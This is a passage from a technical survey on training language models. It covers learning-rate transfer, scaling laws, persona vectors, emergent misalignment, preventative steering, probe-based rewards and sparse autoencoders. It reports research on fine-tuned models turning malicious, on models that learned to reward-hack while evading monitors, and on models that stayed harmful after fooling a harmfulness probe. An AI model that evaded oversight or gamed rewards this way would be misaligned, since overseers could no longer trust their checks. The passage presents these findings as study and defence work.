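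Dey and colleagues argue for $\alpha = 1$, a version they call CompleteP. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. A training step changes their product by

$$w_1\,\Delta w_2 + w_2\,\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2.$$

The last term's size relative to the others scales as $L^{\alpha-1}$. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the network becomes 100 times deeper, this relative size falls to a tenth of its earlier value, so the deep network no longer learns in the same way as the shallow one. If $\alpha = 1$, the relative size doesn't change with depth.

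In tests with 2 to 128 layers, only CompleteP kept the best learning rate stable. In models with 1.5 billion non-embedding weights, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach the same loss at 32 layers and 34.4% less at 179 layers.

Apple researchers disagree with Dey and colleagues about how much the choice of $\alpha$ matters. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found that learning rates also transferred across depth with $\alpha = 0.5$, and their largest model did slightly better with it. They pointed out that the public code for CompleteP had not followed the CompleteP paper's recommendation for one of Adam's settings. Dey and colleagues have since corrected the code, but nobody seems to have settled the disagreement.

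The answer may depend on the optimiser, the method that turns measured errors into weight changes. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) tested Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts whole weight matrices instead of individual weights. A rule like the one with $\alpha = 0.5$ failed to transfer the rate across depth, while CompleteP-style rules worked approximately across width. With Shampoo, another such optimiser, CompleteP-style rules worked across both depth and width. The architecture also matters. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that the learning rate did not transfer in nGPT, a normalised transformer, until researchers derived new rules for it.

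Builders often also change the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Yang, Hu and colleagues found in small tests that the best settings were roughly stable across batch sizes and training lengths. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that they were not, and proposed a correction. If the batch becomes $\kappa$ times as large and the total amount of text stays the same, the learning rate should be multiplied by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, so a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate. A larger batch averages out more of the random variation between examples, so each update can safely be larger.

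The best learning rate falls as training gets longer, but studies differ on how much. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it fell roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a run four times as long needs half the rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports a cube-root rule, under which the rate for that longer run would fall by only 37%. That paper used mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token. A builder planning a long run would benefit from measuring the relationship on a few shorter runs with the same kind of model.

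Once the rules cover all these changes, builders can transfer more detailed settings. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate values for different parts of a model with 50 million weights. Training with one set of values for the whole model took 2.3 times as long to reach equally good results. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the separate values still made training roughly 1.3 times as fast.

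### A working rule with a doubtful explanation

The $1/n$ derivation assumes that the changes in a unit's weights line up with its incoming activations. Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment in Llama-style models and found it only briefly, at the start of training. One reason is that each update combined more than a million tokens, far more than the width of any layer. A change that suits one token lines up with that token's activations but is close to random for the others. With so many tokens, these random effects outweigh the alignment.

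Later in training, each step should therefore change the weights by about the same percentage at every width, whereas μP makes the percentage smaller in wide networks. Kosson and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to weight decay, which multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay setting. This shrinking eventually balances the growth from updates, and the percentage change per step then depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$. For example, cutting $\eta$ from 0.008 to 0.0005 while raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.6 keeps the product at 0.0008.

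In their tests, the best learning rate transferred well when they raised $\lambda$ in this way and poorly when they kept it fixed. They concluded that the lower rate in μP helps mainly as a warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start of training. Replacing the lower rate with a suitable warm-up also gave good transfer, though the warm-up could require tuning and training was less stable at high rates.

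*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) offers another explanation. Changing only the embedding layer's learning rate made ordinary settings transfer about as well as μP. This fits the part of the original argument that says a single low rate leaves the embeddings undertrained. It also suggests that μP's other corrections matter less.

Mathematical proofs have not settled the question either. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across width, but that proof covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than transformers. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that even when the best rate approaches a fixed value as the width grows, it may do so too slowly for a small model's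 best rate to be a good estimate of a large model's.

μP therefore resembles the Hall–Petch relation, which engineers could use before anyone agreed on why it held. The aim of keeping internal changes equal across widths has survived the measurements better than the assumption behind the $1/n$ rule. The difference matters in practice, because a builder who lowers the rate but leaves $\lambda$ alone may get poor results on a long run.

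### Predicting loss without looking inside

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of finished training runs. It can predict the loss of a larger or longer run from quantities such as the number of weights and the amount of training text. For a fixed model, one common form is

$$\text{loss} = L_0 + A D^{-\gamma},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and the other constants come from the fit. $L_0$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. To take invented numbers, suppose that $L_0$ is 1.8, $\gamma$ is 0.3, and the loss after 100 billion tokens is 2.2. The part that more text can remove is 0.4. With 500 billion tokens it should fall to $0.4 \times 5^{-0.3} \approx 0.25$, for a loss of about 2.05. A builder can compare this improvement with the cost of the extra training.

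Scaling laws also help builders divide a computing budget between model size and training data. Dey and colleagues follow a rule of about 20 training tokens per weight, which Hoffmann and others derived from such fits in 2022. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a builder following the rule with four times the computation would double both. The rule guides one of the most expensive choices in building a language model, and builders can use it without examining any activations.

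The same method can set the learning rate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion weights, and fitted this formula for the best rate:

$$\eta = 38.46 \times N^{-0.222} \times D^{-0.351},$$

where $N$ is the size of the model. Making the model ten times larger lowers the rate by 40%, and doubling the amount of text lowers it by 22%. The second figure is close to the cube-root rule.

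They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. On two multiple-choice exams, the models with fitted rates scored clearly higher than those with rates transferred by μP. This directly challenges μP on the test of gain, since the fitted baseline ignores internals. But their version of μP also included rules for depth, weight decay and training length, so the result does not show which rule caused the lower scores. Fitting also requires training runs at several sizes, whereas μP can work from one small model.

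A scaling law can be misleading if the training runs behind it used poor settings. Kaplan and others found in 2020 that a width of about 100 times the number of layers worked best, and many builders adopted that ratio. Dey and colleagues argue that the deeper models in these comparisons were at a disadvantage because their learning rates were wrong for their depth. In their tests with up to 1.5 billion weights, the best ratio was below about 60. At the largest size, a ratio of 11.8 still came within 1% of the best loss with CompleteP, while μP needed a ratio of at least 38.7 to come that close. Dey and colleagues also used different data and training lengths than Kaplan and others, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference.

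μP and its extensions can predict which learning rate will train a planned model well, but not what loss it will reach. A scaling law can predict the loss, provided the new run resembles the old ones. Neither reliably predicts particular behaviour. In the GPT-3 experiment, the μP model had a lower loss than the retrained baseline and guessed the last word of a passage correctly more often (73.5% vs 70.8%). When the prompt included several worked examples, it did so less often than the baseline (74.7% vs 77.1%).

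Researchers can fit scaling laws to benchmark scores instead, but they first have to decide which behaviour to measure. Either tool also gives the same prediction for two models with the same size, data and training settings, even if they start from different random weights. In the experiments on parentheses, the starting weights alone could determine whether a model learned to check nesting or only to count.

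## Trait directions used to control fine-tuning

Builders who fine-tune a language model usually want to change one thing, such as how well it writes code, without changing the rest of its behavior. Scaling laws and learning-rate rules don't help them predict whether they will succeed. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws, and the models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples framed the flawed code as educational.

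In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and found that it also occurs in subjects other than code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight such subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. All of the incorrect sets and none of the correct ones made the model misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Misalignment also emerged in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well.

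Wang and colleagues think that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more prominent is an easy way to fit examples of bad advice, but it also brings out the rest of that character's behaviour. If this is right, a builder might be able to find the character in the activations and control it there.

### How researchers compute a persona vector

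Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as malice, sycophancy and the tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact). To compute one, researchers first write two system prompts (instructions that a model reads before a conversation), one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five versions of each and 20 questions likely to bring out the trait. The model answers every question under both kinds of prompt. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the questions for which another language model judges that the two prompts worked as intended.

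The persona vector is then a difference of averages, like the praise direction:

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{+}(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{-}(q_i).$$

Here $h_{+}(q_i)$ is the average activation over the reply to question $i$ under the malicious prompt, and $h_{-}(q_i)$ is the average under the helpful one. Suppose there are two questions and two activations. The malicious replies give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and the helpful replies give (1, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 2), so the persona vector is (3, 0). The second activation depends on the question but not on the trait, so it cancels out.

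A builder might use the vector to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model towards the trait, to predict from a dataset whether fine-tuning will move it that way, or to prevent the movement by steering. The direction seems to be fairly stable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could steer a finished model with vectors from very early in pre-training, and they replicated this on a second model, Apertus-8B. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure fails to extract a vector for some traits, though the researchers could still extract one from a related fine-tuned model. They concluded that persona vectors are better for describing what training has produced than for adjusting a model's traits.

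### Warning signs before a model misbehaves

Wang and colleagues looked for trait directions without choosing the traits in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, here with 2.1 million entries. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, selected 1,000 features with large increases, and steered the model with each. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

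The most effective direction, called the toxic persona, responds in ordinary text mainly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in its activation also distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features produced misalignment in up to 62% of an aligned model's answers and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for the texts most associated with these features, and found stories about villains and domination.

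The most useful result for a builder comes from Wang and colleagues' tests on mixtures of good and bad data. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. But the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, and that model scored zero on the same evaluation. A builder who tracked this feature could therefore notice a problem that the usual behavioural test missed.

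However, the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100, but they needed their test prompts to find out which of the features affected behaviour. They also had to fine-tune a model on each mixture before measuring the increase, so the method gives a warning after a trial run and does not predict misbehaviour from the data alone.

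Scoring the data directly would take less compute, but a builder should compare it with asking a language model to read the dataset and remove bad answers, which could work well. Kaczér and colleagues took their bad legal, medical and security advice from Chua and others, who had kept only examples that two language models classified as dangerous, so those two models could have filtered out the entire set. The set excludes subtler examples that the two models missed. An internal measure might help with those, although in the sycophancy experiments, removing examples flagged from activations hardly reduced the trait.

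A builder who finds misalignment late can also repair it without looking inside the model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on 120 good answers to health questions lowered the score to 0.5%.

### Supplying the trait during training

Steering can suppress a trait in a finished model, but it may damage other abilities. Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This can work because the vector supplies the trait, so the weights no longer have to produce it to fit the data. As a simplified example, suppose the training answers are easiest to produce when the malice score is 6. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the score rises from 0 to 6. If the researcher adds 6 through steering, the score reaches 6 without a change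 to the weights, and it returns to 0 when the steering stops. If the researcher adds only 4, the weights change to supply the remaining 2.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, tested preventative steering while teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to make up answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model hallucinated more. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Steering the model after fine-tuning to reach the same hallucination level cut accuracy to 37%. Only steering after fine-tuning lowered scores much on MMLU, the general exam.

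So preventative steering lost 14 percentage points of the knowledge that the fine-tuning was supposed to add, and this loss did not show up in the MMLU score. Chen and Arditi also tried it on harmless medical data, in case a builder applied it where there was no problem to prevent. It reduced sycophancy and hallucination to about zero and again hardly changed the MMLU score.

An independent test gave less encouraging results. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to between 89% and 100%. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy was still 28%, 60% and 76% in the three models, and hallucination was at least 70% in all of them. They steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, which may explain part of the difference.

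Tang and colleagues also found that steering changed how the models handled harmful requests. Steering with the hallucination vector reduced one model's compliance with such requests from 72% to 4% on the HarmBench benchmark, far more than it reduced hallucination. Much of this drop may just have reversed damage from the hallucination data, which had made the models much more compliant than the sycophancy data had. With the sycophancy vector, compliance rose from 8% to 12% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the largest Qwen model, compliance did not change overall on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on the unsafe prompts in another test. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any of these experiments. Each result comes from a single run, but the vectors clearly affect more than the traits they are named after.

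### Whether simpler methods protect as well

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with methods that don't use activations. One is inoculation prompting, which uses a sentence in the prompt instead of a steering vector. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt during training and left it out afterwards. This substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all three of their settings. Wichers and colleagues, who developed the same idea independently in 2025, recommend it as easier to implement than steering.

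Another simple method is to mix some harmless conversations into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues chose them by how much worse a misaligned model predicted the answer than an aligned one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{misaligned model's loss} - \text{aligned model's loss}}{\text{aligned model's loss}}.$$

An answer with losses of 2.4 and 2.0 scores 0.2. A high score means the answer is hard to fit by adopting a malicious character, so training on it pushes the model away from that character. The researchers removed refusals because these made the models' answers less coherent. They then added the best remaining examples to the training data, increasing its size by 5%.

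These are averages for Qwen2.5-7B over four datasets of bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice:

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
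| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The last column shows how well the model learned what the data taught. Here the data taught bad answers, but a company that lets customers fine-tune its models needs to know whether its protection will block what customers are trying to teach. Preventative steering gave the best protection and the most coherent answers, but it interfered with learning in three of the four subjects. On bad legal advice, for example, the share of bad answers fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. The selected examples protected almost as well without this interference. The inoculation prompt worked better on a model with 32 billion weights.

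On harmless tasks, steering did no damage in ordinary fine-tuning, and it raised accuracy on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%. It did do damage in reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics problems normally improved a small Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with the malice vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at high strength. This is probably because the model has to learn from its own attempts, and the vector makes those attempts worse. With the inoculation prompt instead of the vector, the model still reached 91%.

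Preventative steering therefore works, and a builder can set its strength, but it isn't clearly better than choosing good data. The simpler methods may also have hidden weaknesses. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies, including inoculation prompts and harmless data, can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, though it did not test preventative steering. Knowledge of activations may help find those contexts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring the suppressed behaviour back more strongly when their activations resemble those produced by the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than text similarity does.

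Concept ablation fine-tuning, another method from 2025, does the reverse of preventative steering. At each training step, it removes an unwanted concept from the activations:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

where $v$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. With $v$ = (0, 1, 0), the activations (3, 5, 1) become (3, 0, 1). The model has to fit the data without the concept, and the researchers stop removing it when training ends. This is more likely to work if the data can be fitted well in another way. Insecure code, for example, can be learned as a narrow habit of writing bad code. If only the unwanted concept fits the data, the model has a strong incentive to represent it in some other direction.

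### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to apply this kind of control to every training example. In its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company calls this approach intentional design. It involves working out which concepts an example would strengthen in the model, then choosing which of them the model should learn.

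The essay's example is a mathematics problem solved in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's mathematics but also teach it to talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire measures how much of the gradient (the list of changes that would reduce the error fastest) lies along the direction of each feature in a sparse autoencoder. The breakdown includes pirate speech, mathematics, and incidental features such as encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

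Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient eventually fails, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. The essay gives no measurements for this, but it fits findings on fact editing, where changes at many different layers can produce the same answer. Goodfire's general rule is "not fighting backprop", meaning that an intervention should not oppose what the training data reward. Preventative steering follows this rule because it supplies the rewarded trait externally.

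Goodfire's main example so far is a method for reducing hallucination. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method on Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. All the results are Goodfire's own. The researchers had Gemma write long answers to factual questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, marked which claims were false. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce these judgements.

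When a probe flags a claim, the method prompts Gemma in a separate conversation to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two other probes estimate how good the retraction or correction is, and reinforcement learning uses their scores as rewards. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text. The reward also depends on whether the original model judges the text to be readable and on topic.

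Goodfire reports 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of this depends on running the probes alongside the finished model and picking the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without the probes and repeated attempts, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. Inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which added another 35 percentage points. The corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, Gemma hallucinated roughly 31% less before any reinforcement learning, so the probes were useful without that training.

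The probes detected 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and Gemma handled 42% of those badly. The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so the training did not simply make it more cautious. Its scores on most standard tests were nearly unchanged, though its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

The evidence for using the probes over simpler methods is fairly strong. When Gemma generated 256 possible corrections and graded them in writing, the ones it chose succeeded almost 15 percentage points less often than those chosen by the reward probes. Its activations held information about the quality of a correction that was missing from its written grades. Using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost an estimated $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. But Gemini provided both the labels for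 the probes and the final grades. The researchers checked these by hand, but a different grader would better test whether the model had become more accurate or had learned to produce answers that Gemini grades as correct.

### Whether training on a probe spoils it as a check

Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability to check models after training, for example to find out whether a model is lying when its answers look honest. They worry that a model trained against a probe will keep the unwanted behaviour but no longer show the signs the probe detects. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on such tools "the most forbidden technique". If they are right, a builder who uses a probe to improve a model may lose the means to check it.

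In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers took models that complied with harmful requests and trained them directly against a probe for harmfulness. The probe soon stopped detecting anything, but the models remained harmful. Suppose the probe flags a reply when one activation is above 0. Training can lower that activation without changing the reply, and because it backpropagates through the probe, the gradients show exactly which changes will do this.

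In Goodfire's design, the trained model can't get a higher reward just by changing its own activations. The frozen copy reads only the finished text, and the same text always produces the same activations in the copy, so the trained model has to write something different. It might still find text that fools the copy. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this, and their probes ranked corrections equally well using the trained model's activations or the original's. They acknowledge that more training could change the result.

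Reinforcement learning does not make a probe safe in general. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it cheating to get a high score. The model consistently learned to cheat while evading the monitor. This happened both with probes and with language models that judged only the text, so the problem isn't unique to internal signals. Less accurate simulated monitors worked better when their errors were unrelated to one another, presumably because a model can exploit consistent errors but not random ones. Unlike Goodfire's reward, which did nothing to favour hallucination, the reward in this study was higher when the model cheated undetected.

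One remedy is to keep updating the probe as the model changes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, this reduced harmfulness and raised the honesty of Qwen3-14B from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. On one model, with fewer than 5,000 pairs of examples, it also balanced safety and general ability better than preference training on the same data. But the probe did not specify what a good reply looked like. The models trained against the harmfulness probe almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other replies were garbled.

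Updating the probes could make the loss of monitoring worse, since it rewards a model for becoming hard to probe. The researchers tested for this by training new probes from scratch on the finished models. Given one harmful and one harmless reply, the new probes scored the harmful one higher 85% to 90% of the time, about as often as on the original models. For dishonesty, the figure was 98% to 99%. These results are encouraging, but the models had at most 14 billion weights, the training was limited in length, and none of the models was actively trying to deceive its examiners.

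These experiments test the concern about Goodfire's approach but do not replicate its result. The closest independent work is *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which also used internal signals and a frozen judge to reward answers faithful to their sources, but in a system of several cooperating models.

Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training needs fast tools such as probes, while a final test can use slower, more thorough ones, including language models that investigate the activations. Goodfire acknowledges that this is still hypothetical, and that many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might also evade the others.

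## Readable features and neurons compared with simpler methods

The toxic persona feature came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which often finds readable directions without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. But a builder who wants to change or monitor a model can also write a better prompt, fine-tune it, or train a probe on labelled examples, and most direct comparisons have favoured these simpler methods. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, gave a different reason for doing without SAEs, arguing that the network's own neurons are already readable.

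### Training a sparse autoencoder

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share them.

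Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, whose directions point 120° apart. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is cos 120° = −0.5. If the next layer sets negative readings to zero, only the first feature's reading remains. When two features are active together, the reading for each of them falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best when features seldom occur together, but each neuron still responds to more than one feature.

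Researchers train an SAE to undo this sharing. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from it:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

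The function $\sigma$ keeps a number if it reaches a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds. Training adjusts both matrices, along with the thresholds and the constants $b$, to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter and usually more readable descriptions, but they are less accurate.

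Training an SAE on this loss can make it leave out something the network uses. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and there are two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). To describe the activations (2, 0.2) exactly, the SAE needs both features, which gives a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. With the first feature alone, the error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty is 0.1, so the loss is 0.14. Training therefore favours using only the first feature, even if a later layer depends on the second number.

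The loss may also favour features that the network does not treat as units. A third feature with the direction (1, 1) can describe the activations (2, 2) by itself for a penalty of 0.1, half the penalty for using the other two. If the first direction stands for France and the second for cooking, the SAE might learn a feature for French cooking, although the network handles the two subjects separately. Jørgensen and Hansen warn that an SAE's features may not be a complete list, and they cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features.

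### Steering on AxBench

In 2024 Anthropic researchers strengthened an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, which then kept bringing the bridge into its answers. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and others published in 2025, tests whether this kind of steering is any better than the alternatives. A model answers ordinary instructions while the tester tries to make it include a concept, such as baseball. Another language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for its fluency, for how well it follows the instruction, and for whether it includes the concept naturally. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

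$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}.$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat "baseball" and ignore the question.

Prompting was the most effective method of steering, ahead of fine-tuning, and SAEs did poorly. The benchmark also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. A simple difference of averages, calculated like the praise direction, did very well on this test, and SAEs again fell behind. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting has an unfair advantage in steering, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Such an advantage matters to someone measuring how well an SAE has captured a concept, but not to a builder who only needs a method that works.

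In their reply, Jørgensen and Hansen kept the benchmark's instructions and ratings but changed how they chose the features, the labels and the steering strength. AxBench had used existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website, whereas they used the topic tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted a tag if the share passed a threshold. They then looked for the features that best predicted each tag, penalizing false alarms so heavily that, for a tag on 1% of posts, one false alarm counted about ten times as much as one missed post. They dropped tags that had too few posts, dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

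To steer, they fixed a feature's strength at $\alpha$ and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The change to the activations is therefore

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,v_f,$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's natural strength and $v_f$ its direction. This is the same operation as ordinary steering, with a direction from the SAE. By their account, AxBench had used one strength for all features. They tried 20 strengths for each feature and chose the best one separately, scoring it on answers they had not used to choose it.

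With these changes, features from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Prompting still scored higher. The comparison with LoRA is indirect, because LoRA's score came from the original benchmark and its original concepts. Prompting improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to their own labels, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too.

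The reply gives better evidence that the labels were right. The features scored close to prompting on the rating for including the concept. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from choosing good features. This evidence helps a researcher who wants to know what a feature does. It is less useful to a builder, who usually starts with a behaviour and needs a feature for it, because a test of the 50 best matches does not show how often a suitable feature exists. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

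### Probes that detect harmful requests

Features seem better suited to monitoring, which leaves the model unchanged, but a simpler method outperformed them in a test that Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. A linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training new SAEs on conversations closed about half of that gap.

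This result disappointed researchers, who had hoped that readable SAE features would carry over to new prompts better than an ordinary probe. They may have failed to do so because the SAE discards part of the activations, which the ordinary probe can still use. After this and related work, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

By January 2026 Google had deployed probes for detecting misuse in public versions of Gemini. Its researchers had found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so they changed how the probes combined information across tokens. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced six probes for detecting cybersecurity misuse along with Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the appeal of probes is that they need little computation. The model has already computed the activations, so a linear probe on 4,096 of them needs only 4,096 multiplications per token, while a separate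 monitoring model with a billion weights needs roughly a billion.

A builder can adjust how these probes are used, such as by setting the threshold for sending a conversation to a slower check. A readable feature might still be useful if the builder doesn't know which kind of misuse to look for or has no labelled examples of it, but those cases need to be tested separately.

### Features from untrained networks

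Researchers often judge an SAE by how well people or language models can explain its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this measure with a null model, a comparison case that lacks what is being measured. They used a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, so a measure of learned features should give it a much lower score than a trained one.

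They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they trained SAEs on the trained model, on the model before any training, and on versions in which they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. One of these random versions kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they gave the trained model new random numbers for every token each time it appeared, so the same word never had the same input twice.

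For 100 features per SAE, a language model then read texts on which the feature was active and wrote an explanation of it. To score the explanation, the researchers marked tokens in other examples and asked the language model whether the marks fit the explanation. The scores for random networks were often close to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models, while the control with changing tokens scored near chance. Standard measures of how well the SAE rebuilt the activations also didn't clearly separate random networks from trained ones.

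One plausible reason is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences. A random network still gives a word similar activations each time it appears. An SAE can therefore find a pattern for "Tuesday" in those activations, and a language model can explain it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated a feature. If a share $p_i$ of the feature's total activation falls on token $i$, its entropy is

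$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, since the control with changing tokens also had high entropy.

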